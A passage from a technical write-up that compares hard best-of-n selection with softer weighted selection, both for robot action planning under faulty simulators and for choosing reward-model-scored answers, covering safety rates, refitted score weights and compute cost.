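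Khattar and colleagues chose this group after seeing the results, because it showed a strong decline, which favours the smaller number of candidates. But the decline persisted when they increased the runs per case from 10 to 18, with safe completion at 77 percent for 30 candidates and 64 percent for 75. The average predicted score of the selected actions also fell, so this is not a textbook case of reward hacking. Single tasks show larger changes, but on much weaker evidence. The rate for handing over a soda can with position noise fell from 50 percent with 5 candidates to 10 percent with 75, but each figure comes from ten episodes, and the 90 percent intervals are 27 to 73 percent and 2 to 35 percent.

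### Refitting the weights on safety and progress

Khattar and colleagues also tried changing the score instead of the sharpness. Following the SLOP procedure of Wang and colleagues, they fitted one weight for safety and one for progress, separately for each fault. They chose the weights that maximize the average score an accurate simulator gives to the selected action. They fitted the weights for the two arm faults on three task cases and tested them on the other 57, but used the same 60 cases to fit and test the weights for position noise.

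The table compares the original and fitted weights. Both use soft selection from 75 candidates at β = 16. The weight columns show how strongly one point of each score affects the choice, accounting for β and the division by spread. The original rule gives safety and progress the same weight.

| Simulator fault | Original weight | Fitted, safety | Fitted, progress | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
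| Under-responsive arm | 326 | 109 | 86 | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Over-responsive arm | 350 | 93 | 193 | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |
| Position noise | 73 | 0 | 135 | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |

Only the over-responsive arm improved on both safe completions and violations, and the gains were slight. The under-responsive arm got worse on both. With position noise, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and safe completions and violations both rose.

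The weights changed both the sharpness of selection and the balance between the two scores. With the under-responsive arm, the fitted rule is three to four times softer than the original, so its poor result may come from too much softness rather than a bad balance. Khattar and colleagues note that the comparison covers the whole procedure, not just the balance.

The overall size of the weights may also depend partly on how long the fit ran. Each weight started at 1, and the optimizer made 200 updates with a step size of about 0.05, so a weight could rise by roughly 10. The progress weight for the over-responsive arm ended at 12.1 before multiplication by β, which suggests it was still rising when the fit stopped. A longer fit might have given a sharper rule.

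Refitting the weights did best in the human-safety group where hard selection had declined. With 75 candidates, 43 of 50 episodes ended in safe completion and 2 had violations, compared with 34 and 6 for soft selection with the original weights. With the fitted weights, going from 30 candidates to 75 raised safe completion from 80 to 86 percent instead of lowering it. But hard selection with the original weights and 30 candidates had already reached 82 percent, or 41 episodes, so refitting gained only two episodes over that baseline.

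### Candidates needed for the same quality

Soft selection always needs more candidates than hard selection to reach the same expected proxy reward, because returning anything other than the top scorer lowers that reward. For true reward, the difference in the number of candidates needed depends on where the reward model fails. The experimental results don't include how many candidates each rule needs for equal quality, but the worked examples show how large the difference can be.

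| Example | Rule | Average draws | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward peaks at the 92nd percentile | Hard, n = 10 | 10 | 0.671 |
| | Best-of-Poisson, μ = 12.4 | 13.4 | 0.667 |
| | Soft, n = 100, β = 14.4 | 100 | 0.672 |
| True reward falls to zero over the top 5 percent | Hard, n = 5 | 5 | 0.716 |
| | Soft, n = 50, β = 7.5 | 50 | 0.71 |

In both examples, soft selection from a large pool takes about ten times as many draws as hard selection for nearly the same true reward. If each answer in the first example has 500 tokens, soft selection generates 50,000 tokens instead of 5,000, and the reward model scores 100 answers instead of ten. The AlpacaFarm runs with a peak should show the same pattern, since soft selection only matched the peak that best-of-n had reached with fewer candidates.

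The extra compute is spent on generating the large pool of answers. Soft best-of-12 uses the same compute as hard best-of-12, apart from the negligible work of calculating the weights. A developer with labelled answers could therefore first find the best n for hard selection, then check on other prompts whether a finite β improves on it.

In robot control, candidates must be generated and simulated at every decision. A full episode has 200 control steps and 40 decisions, so 75 candidates per decision require 3,000 proposed action sequences and 3,000 short simulations, compared with 200 of each for 5 candidates. With the perfect simulator, safe completion was about 50 percent with 5 candidates and did not rise with more, although violations fell to 4.5 percent with 75. Khattar and colleagues tested soft selection across all 60 cases only with 75 candidates, so it is unknown whether a softer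 choice among 5 or 10 would have given the same gains with a fraction of the computation.
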